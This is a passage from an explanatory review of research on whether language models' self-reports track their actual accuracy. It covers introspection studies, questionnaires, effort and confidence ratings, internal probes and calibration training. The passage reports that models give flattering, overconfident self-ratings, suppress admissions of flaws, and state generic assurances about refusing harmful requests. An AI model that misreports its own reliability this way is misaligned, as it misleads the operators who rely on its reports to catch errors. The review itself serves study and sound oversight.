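### What fine-tuning teaches

Perhaps models lack self-knowledge only because nobody has trained them to have it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. In a typical training example, the model was shown several questions of one kind and had to say how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct response was the model's measured rate. The researchers used such answers to calculate how strongly the model leans towards saying yes whatever the question, a tendency that varies a lot between models.

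The training worked on new categories of question, but it also changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict. Before training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.76. After training, they correlated at 0.85 with its new behaviour and at 0.95 with its old behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before training. Retraining on the new behaviour could change the behaviour again. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour barely changed during training, and its predictions reached about 0.95 on both measures, so the problem is not inevitable.

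The skill stayed narrow, however. In another run, the researchers trained models to predict a detail of their response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 46% to 74% on new prompts, but its self-reports about behaviour across situations only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that information about the next response exists inside the model while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the report. On their account, a rate over many situations is not present in any single pass through the model, so training can only teach it as a fact to memorise. If they are right, training should improve a model's rating of one particular answer more easily than its description of its general tendencies.

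### The dispute over privileged access

The underlying dispute is about whether a model has any privileged access to itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates such access with hunger, which people know they feel without having to watch their own behaviour as an outsider would.

The best-known evidence that self-reports are informative about the model comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Models had to predict properties of a hypothetical response, such as its second character or whether a number would be even, without reasoning in writing first. The researchers fine-tuned both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama then predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama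 scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. A shortage of data does not explain GPT-4o's lower score on Llama, because its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best because no other model resembles it as closely. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so GPT-4o might predict Llama's behavior poorly even if Llama cannot observe its own workings. A fair test needs to compare a model's predictions about itself with those made by a nearly identical model.

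They built such a test from pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's own preference between two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ is the difference in the log probabilities it assigns to them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They then asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its replies should follow them more closely than they follow a near-copy's. The 21 open models had no special training for the task and included several versions of one model that differed only in their random starting point. Once Song and colleagues accounted for how similar two models were, a model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. Even within one model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models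 mostly judged the grammar correctly, so they evidently understood the questions, but they seem to have answered from general knowledge of grammar.

A second experiment by Binder and colleagues is harder to explain by similarity. They took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

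A model may predict its own behaviour by working through the hypothetical prompt internally and reading off the result. Binder and colleagues suggest this themselves, and it fits their models' failure to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a model can't work through a whole story before giving its first word. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared for sycophancy, where Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

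Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence of the same process. When they showed a model factual questions and asked how a different, named model would do, its predictions matched its own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The predictions evidently drew on the model's own processing of the questions, even though they were meant to describe another model. The model has this information but does not identify it as being about itself. A confidence rating might still benefit from it, since the model has usually just worked through the question.

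The two sides also disagree about what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, on which a report counts if it reflects the model's internal activity when it makes the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that the report must also be more accurate than what another model could infer. In its test, models judged whether they had written a text at high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text. The stricter definition is more useful to an operator because it tests whether asking a model about itself works better than asking another model.

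The dispute remains open. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) credits Jack Lindsey of Anthropic with demonstrating privileged access in 2025. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) describes the question as still debated and says that its own results don't settle it for models without fine-tuning. Positive results so far mostly concern short outputs or specially trained models, so an operator can't assume that an ordinary model has the same access to its own tendencies.

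### What questionnaires measure

Many studies have looked for self-knowledge in models by giving them psychological questionnaires. Pikuliak (2024) warned in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* that polls and questionnaires designed for people could easily produce false results about models. Two later studies show why a model's answers can be consistent without being informative.

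Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models a scale of self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to cope with tasks. The models rated from 1 to 4 ten statements such as "I can always manage to solve difficult problems if I try hard ...". They did this once without a task and again after maths problems, common-sense questions and summaries. When asked three times, the models gave identical scores on 95% of the items.

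The models' self-ratings had little to do with their performance. Grok 4 rated itself highest overall, at 31 out of 40 in every condition, yet left important details out of two of its three summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave itself 18 every time and did well. Qwen3-30B gave itself the lowest possible score, 10, when it had no task, and 30 after three maths problems.

This is weaker evidence against self-ratings than it may appear. All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, so no rating could have separated good performance from bad on those tasks. The mismatch comes from three summaries per model. In addition, the scale is about coping in general, and one item is about getting one's way when someone objects, which has no bearing on whether a summary is complete. The study does show that getting the same score when a question is repeated is no evidence that the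 score is right.

If the answers don't reflect ability, their stability needs another explanation. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, trace it to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They wrote a 48-item questionnaire based on how models' answers vary and gave it to 206 open-weight models, 67 of which they could score both before and after post-training.

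They propose that post-training changes how a model describes itself in two ways. First, it adds a warm and engaged personality. Agreement with statements about warmth, meaning and positive feeling rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Second, in some models it suppresses claims that might seem unsafe, such as distress, loss of control or personal flaws. In an earlier group of 41 models, the quarter that made the fewest such claims scored 0.19 for agreement with statements of distress when speaking for themselves and 0.47 when playing a human, so they were able to produce the statements but tended not to apply them to themselves.

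The suppression varies by developer and seems stronger in larger models, though Plisiecki and colleagues had not planned to test for size and want to see that finding repeated. Some of the change they found between models before and after post-training could come from how they asked the questions, because models without post-training don't follow a chat format and had to be questioned differently.

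Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that self-reports mainly reveal response policies that training has shaped. This plausibly explains the flattering bias, since training can suppress admissions of flaws. It also casts doubt on ratings such as self-esteem or how pleasant a task was, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected alongside confidence and effort. These ratings resemble the questionnaire's items, so a model might answer them from its trained personality. But a policy only determines how a model usually talks about itself. The same model could still rate a bad answer lower than a good one, and Plisiecki and colleagues did not test for that.

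### Judging one answer is a different task

Defenders of structured self-reports can accept nearly all of this, because a rating can flag a wrong answer without expressing self-knowledge. When a model rereads its sentence about the boiling point of ethanol and reports that the kelvin value is missing, it uses the same evidence as any other reader. The report is still useful because it is true.

Blandfort and Pawar test whether a model can predict how often it will behave in a certain way across a set of situations. A gate instead requires an estimate of whether a single answer, already written, is likely to be wrong. Even when the models saw the exact questions, the researchers averaged the models' predictions over each subject or type of situation before scoring them.

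Their results on factual knowledge come closest to what a gate needs. A model saw each question and estimated its chance of answering correctly, and the researchers compared its average estimate for each subject with its accuracy there. The correlation was 0.43, against 0.40 when the model estimated the chances of AI agents in general. Only about 4% of the variation between subjects was specific to any one model, so a good rating would mostly reflect how hard each subject is for models in general. The small difference between the correlations therefore need not show the failure of self-knowledge that sceptics see in it. But the models' estimates also missed much of the difficulty that models share, since other models' average accuracy correlated with a model's accuracy at 0.83.

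A correlation between subjects doesn't show how well a gate would work, because it ignores differences within a subject. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions with 60% accuracy and 100 physics questions with 90%. If it states 60% confidence on every history question and 90% on every physics question, the correlation between subjects is perfect. Its ratings give an AUROC of 0.70 overall, but they can't separate a right history answer from a wrong one. Suppose another model is 75% accurate in both subjects and gives all its right answers the same high rating and all its wrong answers the same low one. Its ratings would make a perfect gate, but a comparison between subjects wouldn't show this, because its average rating is the same in both.

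Averaging can also hide what is specific to a model. Two models that each get 80% of law questions right may miss different ones. The 4% figure applies to whole subjects, and the share could be much larger for individual questions. According to Binder and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found mixed but generally positive evidence in 2022 that models of about GPT-3's level predicted their own knowledge better than another model could.

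Given the sceptical results, an operator should not decide which work to give a model by asking what it is good at. When the models were given only a description of the subject, without the questions, their predictions of their own accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual accuracy. An operator also should not accept a model's assurance that it would refuse a harmful request, because such statements are generic and biased towards good behaviour. Measuring a similar model would be more informative than asking the model itself.

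The sceptics raise the standard of proof for ratings of single answers. A rating that reflects only general difficulty could come from another model, perhaps more accurately. Such a rating would also tend to miss errors peculiar to the model in use. For example, a model that a company has fine-tuned on faulty records might fail questions that are easy for most models. An operator can check for both problems by having a second model rate the same answers and comparing the two AUROCs, adding a probe to the comparison if the first model's activations are available.

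## What effort, ability and confidence ratings measure

The comparison with a second model matters most for effort ratings, on which Bhattacharyya and colleagues base much of their argument for asking about more than confidence. In their tests of twelve models on 38 tasks, effort and ability ratings usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did. But it is unclear what an effort rating measures in a language model, which doesn't get tired and does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. The result also differs from what psychologists have found in people. In one study they cite, which used short logic tasks, confidence predicted correctness better than effort did, while effort better predicted how long the task took.

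There are four plausible explanations. The model may monitor its own work and report more effort when an answer is going badly. It may recognise questions that look hard. It may base its rating on the length of the answer it has just written. Or models may spread their effort ratings over more of the scale, while their confidence ratings cluster at the top. More than one could be true, but only monitoring would catch a careless mistake on an easy question.

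Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked how much effort the model had spent rather than how much the task required, because they thought the second question would only measure how hard the task is. But a model may not treat the two questions as different, so the wording doesn't settle what the rating measures.

### The ratings are not noise

Bhattacharyya and colleagues first tested whether changing the rating format changed the ratings, using four models and a small set of tasks. They replaced the numbers 1 to 10 with ten phrases running from "not at all" to "completely" and measured how closely the two sets of ratings agreed, with 1 meaning they were identical. Agreement was 0.78 to 0.89 for effort and 0.78 to 0.95 for confidence, but only about 0.55 to 0.61 for self-esteem.

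They also asked for one rating at a time instead of all seven together. Agreement was then above 0.9 for both effort and confidence. The main prompt always put confidence last, after the model had written six other ratings, but this order evidently made little difference.

A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why the ratings move together, gave similar results. In most of the larger models, effort, ability, understanding and confidence shared one factor, while pleasantness, goals and self-esteem shared another. In the smallest models, all the ratings shared a single factor. In the two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, effort ratings did not tend to fall as the other ratings rose, so a high effort rating from one of these models may not mean that the answer is doubtful.

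These checks show that the ratings aren't random, but the results fit all four explanations. They also suggest that in the larger models, effort ratings partly measure the same thing as confidence ratings. The effort rating can still help, for example by breaking the tie when two answers both get 9 for confidence but one gets 3 for effort and the other gets 6.

### Scales that models barely use

Ties are common because many confidence ratings are at the top of the scale. Across the twelve models, 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10 out of 10. Only 6.0% of effort ratings were 1 out of 10, the equivalent of full confidence.

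Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied this bunching by giving six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and was right on 85% of those questions.

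A small example shows what bunching does to AUROC. Suppose a fine-grained rating would give three right answers 98, 96 and 93, and three wrong answers 91, 88 and 70. The right answer has the higher rating in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1. Now suppose the model reports 100 for everything above 85. All three right answers and two of the wrong ones get 100, so six of the nine pairs are ties. Ties count half, and the AUROC falls to

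$$\frac{3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 6}{9} \approx 0.67$$

The ties lowered the AUROC here because they removed an informative ordering. If the order among those five answers had been random, merging them would not have changed the AUROC on average. So a more even spread of effort ratings improves the AUROC only if the extra distinctions help predict which answers are wrong.

To find out whether confidence ratings lose information in this way, Dai and Wang varied the scale. They scored each version with meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well people's confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones. In the version they used, one picks a cut-off and finds the share $H$ of right answers with confidence above it and the share $F$ of wrong answers with confidence above it. Then

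$$\text{meta-}d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A score of 0 means that confidence is equally high on right and wrong answers. If 84% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones were above the cut-off, the score would be about 1.84, which is what GPT-5.2 got on the 0 to 100 scale.

A scale from 0 to 20 did better for every model, including a seventh that Dai and Wang added for this comparison, and a scale from 0 to 5 did worst. GPT-5.2 rose to 1.92 on the 0 to 20 scale, a modest gain similar to reducing the share of wrong answers above the cut-off from 20% to about 18%. The advantage persisted when Dai and Wang made the models' output more random and when they reworded the prompt, but they ran these checks on only one or two models.

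Models' ratings seem to depend partly on the numbers in the scale. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, models did not spread their answers over the new range, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside the range 21% of the time. Dai and Wang also examined the probabilities two open models assigned to possible ratings. On the 0 to 100 scale, multiples of five received more than 90% of the probability among the leading candidates. They suspect that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text.

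There is reason to be cautious about which scale is best, because Dai and Wang placed their cut-offs at 90% and 95% of the range. On a 0 to 10 scale, only a rating of 10 lies above either cut-off, whereas on a 0 to 20 scale, both 19 and 20 lie above the lower one. Some of the difference between scales may therefore depend on which numbers a model tends to give. Dai and Wang accept that a measure covering all cut-offs would be more complete.

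Even so, Dai and Wang's results suggest that the 1-to-10 scale Bhattacharyya and colleagues used doesn't suit confidence ratings. Dai and Wang's closest version, 0 to 10, scored 0.09 to 0.18 lower than their 0-to-20 scale for all seven models. They varied the scale only for confidence, so effort ratings might gain just as much from a finer one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran one direct test of the scale explanation. They checked whether each rating predicted errors better on tasks where it varied more. Confidence did (a rank correlation of 0.32), as did ability (0.33), but effort showed no relation (0.04). If effort outperformed the other ratings only because its ratings are more spread out, it should also have predicted errors better on the tasks where they were most spread out. This is some evidence against the explanation, but a comparison across a few dozen tasks is a weak test. The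 6% figure also does not rule out bunching elsewhere on the scale, since a model could give most questions a 3 for effort.

Effort ratings were also better calibrated than confidence ratings, and the rating scale probably explains more of that advantage. To measure calibration, Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted each rating into an estimated chance of success, so a middling effort rating became an estimate of around a half. The study had a standard set of tasks and a hard set. Its six main models answered between 27% and 52% of the hard questions correctly, so that estimate would be fairly close to the actual success rate whatever the model had noticed about its answer. The researchers attribute the low calibration error of pleasantness ratings to their being near the middle, and the same explanation could apply to effort.

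### Long answers, large models and hard questions

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that a model infers its effort from how much it has written. On the standard tasks, effort ratings correlated at 0.29 with prompt length and 0.14 with response length, and both correlations were lower on the hard tasks.

They then tested whether each rating still predicted correctness once they had allowed for length. For each model they fitted

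$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + \beta_3 r)$$

where $r$ is the rating, $\mathbf{c}$ holds the control variables, here the two lengths, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. They compared this with the same formula without $r$. The gain is the increase in McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit on which 0.2 already counts as excellent. They repeated the exercise with difficulty in place of length. For that, they had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the tested models, rate from 1 to 10 how easy each question would be for a language model and, separately, for a college graduate.

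| Control variables | Effort, standard | Ability, standard | Confidence, standard | Effort, hard | Ability, hard | Confidence, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response length | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Difficulty for a language model | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Difficulty for a graduate | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
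| Both difficulty ratings | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Answer length explains little, and effort ratings still add the most on both sets of tasks after controlling for it. Length is a rough measure of work, since a short answer can follow long hidden reasoning, but these results don't suggest that models base their effort ratings mainly on how long their answers are.

Once the formula includes Opus's ratings of difficulty, effort adds roughly a tenth as much as it did without them in most comparisons, and confidence adds more than effort in five of the six. Most of effort's apparent advantage over confidence therefore came from information that another model could get by reading the question. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the ratings largely keep their predictive value after this control, which is fair for the ratings in general but not for effort's advantage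 over confidence. On the hard tasks, effort was statistically significant in only six of the twelve models after they controlled for how difficult the tasks would be for a graduate, or for both kinds of difficulty. Ability was the only one of the three ratings that stayed significant in most models under every control, so the evidence that it measures something beyond difficulty is stronger than the evidence for effort.

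Controlling for difficulty can remove too much or too little. A model that really monitored its work would run into trouble mostly on hard questions, so the control also removes some of what monitoring would contribute. But Opus must misjudge how hard some questions are, so part of what remains may be difficulty that it missed.

Other results from the study fit the difficulty explanation. The tasks varied widely in difficulty, with models averaging 94% on recognising a speaker's intent and 4% on the pronunciation of kanji drawn in text characters. In pooled data, a rating that reflected only the kind of task would separate many right answers from wrong ones. Effort ratings distinguish kinds of task, and different models rank the tasks by effort in much the same order. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement on the standard tasks was 0.83 for effort and 0.57 for confidence.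 Effort and ability ratings also predicted errors better in subject areas whose tasks varied more in difficulty. On causal-reasoning tasks taken separately, effort's AUROC was only 0.54, compared with 0.59 for confidence.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' best argument that effort ratings measure more than question difficulty is that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks. Model size correlated with reported effort at −0.45 on the standard set and −0.25 on the hard set, but only weakly with confidence (0.25 and −0.08). The researchers argue that effort ratings should not change with the model if they measure only a fixed property of the question.

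But self-esteem also fell with size, at −0.54, the strongest relation of all. Lower self-esteem is not usually taken as a sign of greater ability, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues urge caution about that figure. Larger models may have learned to describe themselves differently, as the research on questionnaires suggests. Also, if a larger model lowered all its effort ratings by two points, the ratings would correctly reflect its size, but its AUROC would not change. The size result is therefore evidence that effort ratings depend on the model as well as on the question, but not that they track errors in particular answers.

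### Error signals inside the model

Monitoring could use an internal sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such a sign in three families of open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They recorded a model's activations when the prompt asked only for an answer, and trained a linear probe to predict how often the model got each question right in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the binned success rate.

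Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

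The cosine alone doesn't fully support that conclusion. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and two probes with perpendicular directions can still make similar predictions if the features they read tend to occur together. The researchers found more persuasive evidence when they added the confidence direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model stated its confidence. One change raised Mistral-7B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and the other lowered it to 23%. The problems were the same throughout, so stated confidence can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the problem.

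The relation between the two signals also depended on the prompt. To compare prompts, Miao and Ungar found a direction for each signal by subtracting average activations, for example those with low stated confidence from those with high. The two directions agreed weakly when the model only rated its confidence, with a cosine of up to 0.26, but the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected all their main ratings in a single response, so if larger models behave the same way, the confidence ratings in that study came from the less favourable condition. It is unknown whether effort ratings have the same problem.

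Miao and Ungar took their activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any answer to monitor. The probe can therefore only pick up how likely the model is to get the question right. This is the difficulty explanation again, except that the difficulty is specific to this model. They also used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence, and report that calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. An operator who can run such a probe might as well use its output directly.

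A second study, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), tested for errors partway through a calculation. The researchers built 1,400 chains of arithmetic steps from 500 problems. In 900 of the chains, they replaced one earlier result with a wrong one, for example by multiplying it by ten or using the wrong operator. They then trained probes on five model variants of between three and eight billion parameters, one of which used extended reasoning. The probes told corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98. Measures based on token probabilities did far worse.

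When these models had to state their confidence, they used only two ratings, both extreme, and their answers were wrong about equally often at each. So the activations contained a clear trace of the planted error that the stated confidence did not reflect.

But the trace did not predict failure. A model given a wrong intermediate result may carry it forward or recover, and among the corrupted chains, the same probes were close to chance at predicting which ended in a wrong answer. An alarm based on them would go off for a wrong number in the context whether or not it led to a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections. Telling the model to recheck its work spoiled correct chains about as often as it rescued wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score from the probe worked better, but on Llama-3.1-8B it rescued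 only four chains, though it spoiled none.

The probes in these two studies detected different things, although both studies are often described as cases of a model "knowing" more than it states. Neither study's probes detected errors in answers the model had just written. The probe that Alves and Vermeersch trained on a small model comes closer, since it did separate right answers from wrong ones.

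If a model has useful information that it doesn't state, a little training should bring it out. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model that stated confidence $p$ with $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. Under this reward, as with the Brier score, a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and barely changed accuracy, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

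The model's Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that stated 36% every time would score about 0.23, so the model must have distinguished likely right answers from likely wrong ones, not just lowered all its ratings. Guo and colleagues believe that training sharpened a signal the model already had, because its internal representations stayed largely the same and the main change was in how the late layers turned them into a number. This is plausible, but the signal could again be the difficulty of the question.

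Training a model instead to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable changed the late layers much more. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Training can apparently create a new kind of report as well as bring out an existing one, so success after training doesn't show what an untrained model's effort rating measured.

### Experiments that would decide between the explanations

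On present evidence, effort ratings have an advantage mostly because models recognise hard questions. Uneven use of the confidence scale probably also contributes, while answer length contributes little. Nobody has shown that effort ratings reflect monitoring of the answer itself. A few experiments could change this assessment.

The easiest test would compare effort and confidence on similar scales. Researchers could start with the existing data, merging the lowest effort ratings until 37% of all effort ratings share the best value, as 37% of confidence ratings do, and then recalculating the AUROCs. If effort's lead disappeared, it came from the scale. They could then collect both ratings on a 0 to 20 scale to see whether confidence catches up when the model has more values to choose from.

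Opus saw only the questions, so a second model should rate the same answers as the first. If the second model's ratings predicted errors as well as the first model's did, there would be no reason to think the first model was monitoring itself. In some tests, the second model should be a near-copy of the first, as in Song and colleagues' test.

Asking the same question many times would also help. Miao and Ungar already sampled 50 answers per question to measure accuracy. If the model rated its effort after each attempt, the prompt and the difficulty of the question would be the same for all 50 ratings. If the ratings were still worse on the wrong attempts, they would have to reflect something about the attempt itself. An AUROC near 0.5 within questions would mean that effort ratings can't be used to separate a model's right attempts from its wrong ones, however well they do on a mixed set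 of tasks.

The most demanding test would be to intervene on the internal signals, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues also propose as future work. Researchers would weaken the signal that predicts accuracy, without changing the question, and see whether the model reports more effort. They should intervene after the model finishes its answer and before it gives the rating. Otherwise the intervention might make the answer worse, and the rating could change just because the model was rereading a worse answer.

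## Whether self-reports hold up when the questions change

An operator tunes a threshold on questions with known answers and then applies it to whatever users send. Those users may ask about a new subject, write in another language, or bring harder problems or longer tasks, where an early mistake can cause errors in many later steps. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version that gives different answers and ratings for the same questions. Researchers call a difference between the cases used for tuning and those met in use a distribution shift.

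When the questions change, a model's ratings of its own answers can become less reliable in two ways. The ratings may get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Or they may separate them as well as before, but answers rated above the threshold are right less often than they used to be. A new threshold can help with the second problem but can't fix the first.

### One threshold, two kinds of damage

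The gate in the earlier example released 600 of 700 right answers and 100 of 300 wrong ones. If the questions become harder and only 400 of 1,000 answers are right, the gate might still release the same shares of right and wrong answers, or it might also start to release half the wrong ones.

| | Original questions | Harder questions, same shares | Harder questions, half the wrong answers released |
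|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers released | 600 of 700 | 343 of 400 | 343 of 400 |
| Wrong answers released | 100 of 300 | 200 of 600 | 300 of 600 |
| Selective accuracy | 86% | 63% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right, and let $H$ and $F$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that the gate releases. Selective accuracy is then

$$A = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

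The AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it stays at 0.76 in the middle column even though selective accuracy falls by 23 points. A researcher who reported only the AUROC would miss this drop.

The operator could respond by raising the threshold, but only if the rating has enough distinct values above it. If 40% of all answers are right, the gate would have to release right answers at nine times the rate of wrong ones to bring the share of released answers that are right back to 86%. It currently releases them at about 2.6 times the rate.

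### Confidence that barely falls on harder questions

The threshold could stay reliable if the model lowered its ratings as the questions got harder. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B after training it to state calibrated confidence with RLCR, a method that has the same reward as the one Guo and colleagues used. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average stated confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

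Their explanation is that training can adjust only the confidence values that the model tries. Before training, all three models they examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it and $J$ the model's average reward. The push that training gives to that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

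where $\eta_i$ is the internal score that determines how likely the model is to state it. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.4, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.4 in the rest. The better value, 0.4, then gets a push of about 0.003. If the model had stated each value half the time, the push would have been 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before the main training that teaches the model to use the whole scale. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a right answer has a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. With this stage, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across eight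 mathematics datasets, and from 0.51 to 0.73 across eight general reasoning datasets that were not part of the training.

In the same study, most of the calibration improvement from RLCR training on mathematics carried over to general reasoning, but less of the improvement in discrimination did. Expected calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics and from 0.47 to 0.31 on general reasoning. AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics but only from 0.66 to 0.69 on general reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested five training methods, and the four that improved discrimination on mathematics all produced less than half as large a gain on general reasoning. A model can learn from mathematics to lower its confidence in general, which improves calibration on any subject where it was overconfident. It evidently learns less about which of its answers on other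 subjects are wrong.

### From mathematics to science and trivia

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a different kind of report. Their models state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training fits the first to the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second to whether the particular answer is right. They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, and tested them on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table gives results for the second confidence, before and after training.

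| | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

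Calibration improved everywhere, but on GPQA the smaller model became no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.246. A model with the same 38% accuracy that stated 38% on every question would have scored 0.236, so the ratings were slightly worse than a constant. The larger model's ratings were better than a constant on GPQA, and its AUROC was higher on TriviaQA than on the mathematics it had trained on. Discrimination can therefore carry over to a new subject, but an operator can't assume it will.

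SimpleQA is an extreme case because both models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. Even the gate in the worked example, with its AUROC of 0.76, would raise accuracy on such questions from 5% to only 12%. The only sensible policy is to withhold nearly every answer, but with a calibration error of 0.3 or 0.4, the models' stated confidence was still far too high for that.

Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the two targets swapped. On mathematics, the swapped 7B model had a slightly lower calibration error than the original (0.024 against 0.028). It did worse on all three new datasets, including SimpleQA, where its error was 0.529 against 0.296. An operator who chose between these two models by testing them on familiar questions would have picked the one that did worse on the new datasets.

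### Outside evidence can fail in the same way

Sceptics of self-reports would rather trust a probe or a second model. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on questions that differed from their training data, alongside a model trained to state its confidence before answering. All three were trained only on mathematics. The second model, called an assessor, had 1.5 billion parameters and predicted from the question alone whether the main model would answer correctly. The AUROCs below are for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

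| | Mathematics | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Assessor | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Confidence stated before answering, trained | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Confidence stated before answering, untrained | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The probe and the assessor were clearly better than the trained self-report on mathematics and clearly worse on code. On factual questions, neither did much better than asking the untrained model. Li and colleagues suspect that such predictors rely on superficial patterns in the training questions, such as how difficult the questions look.

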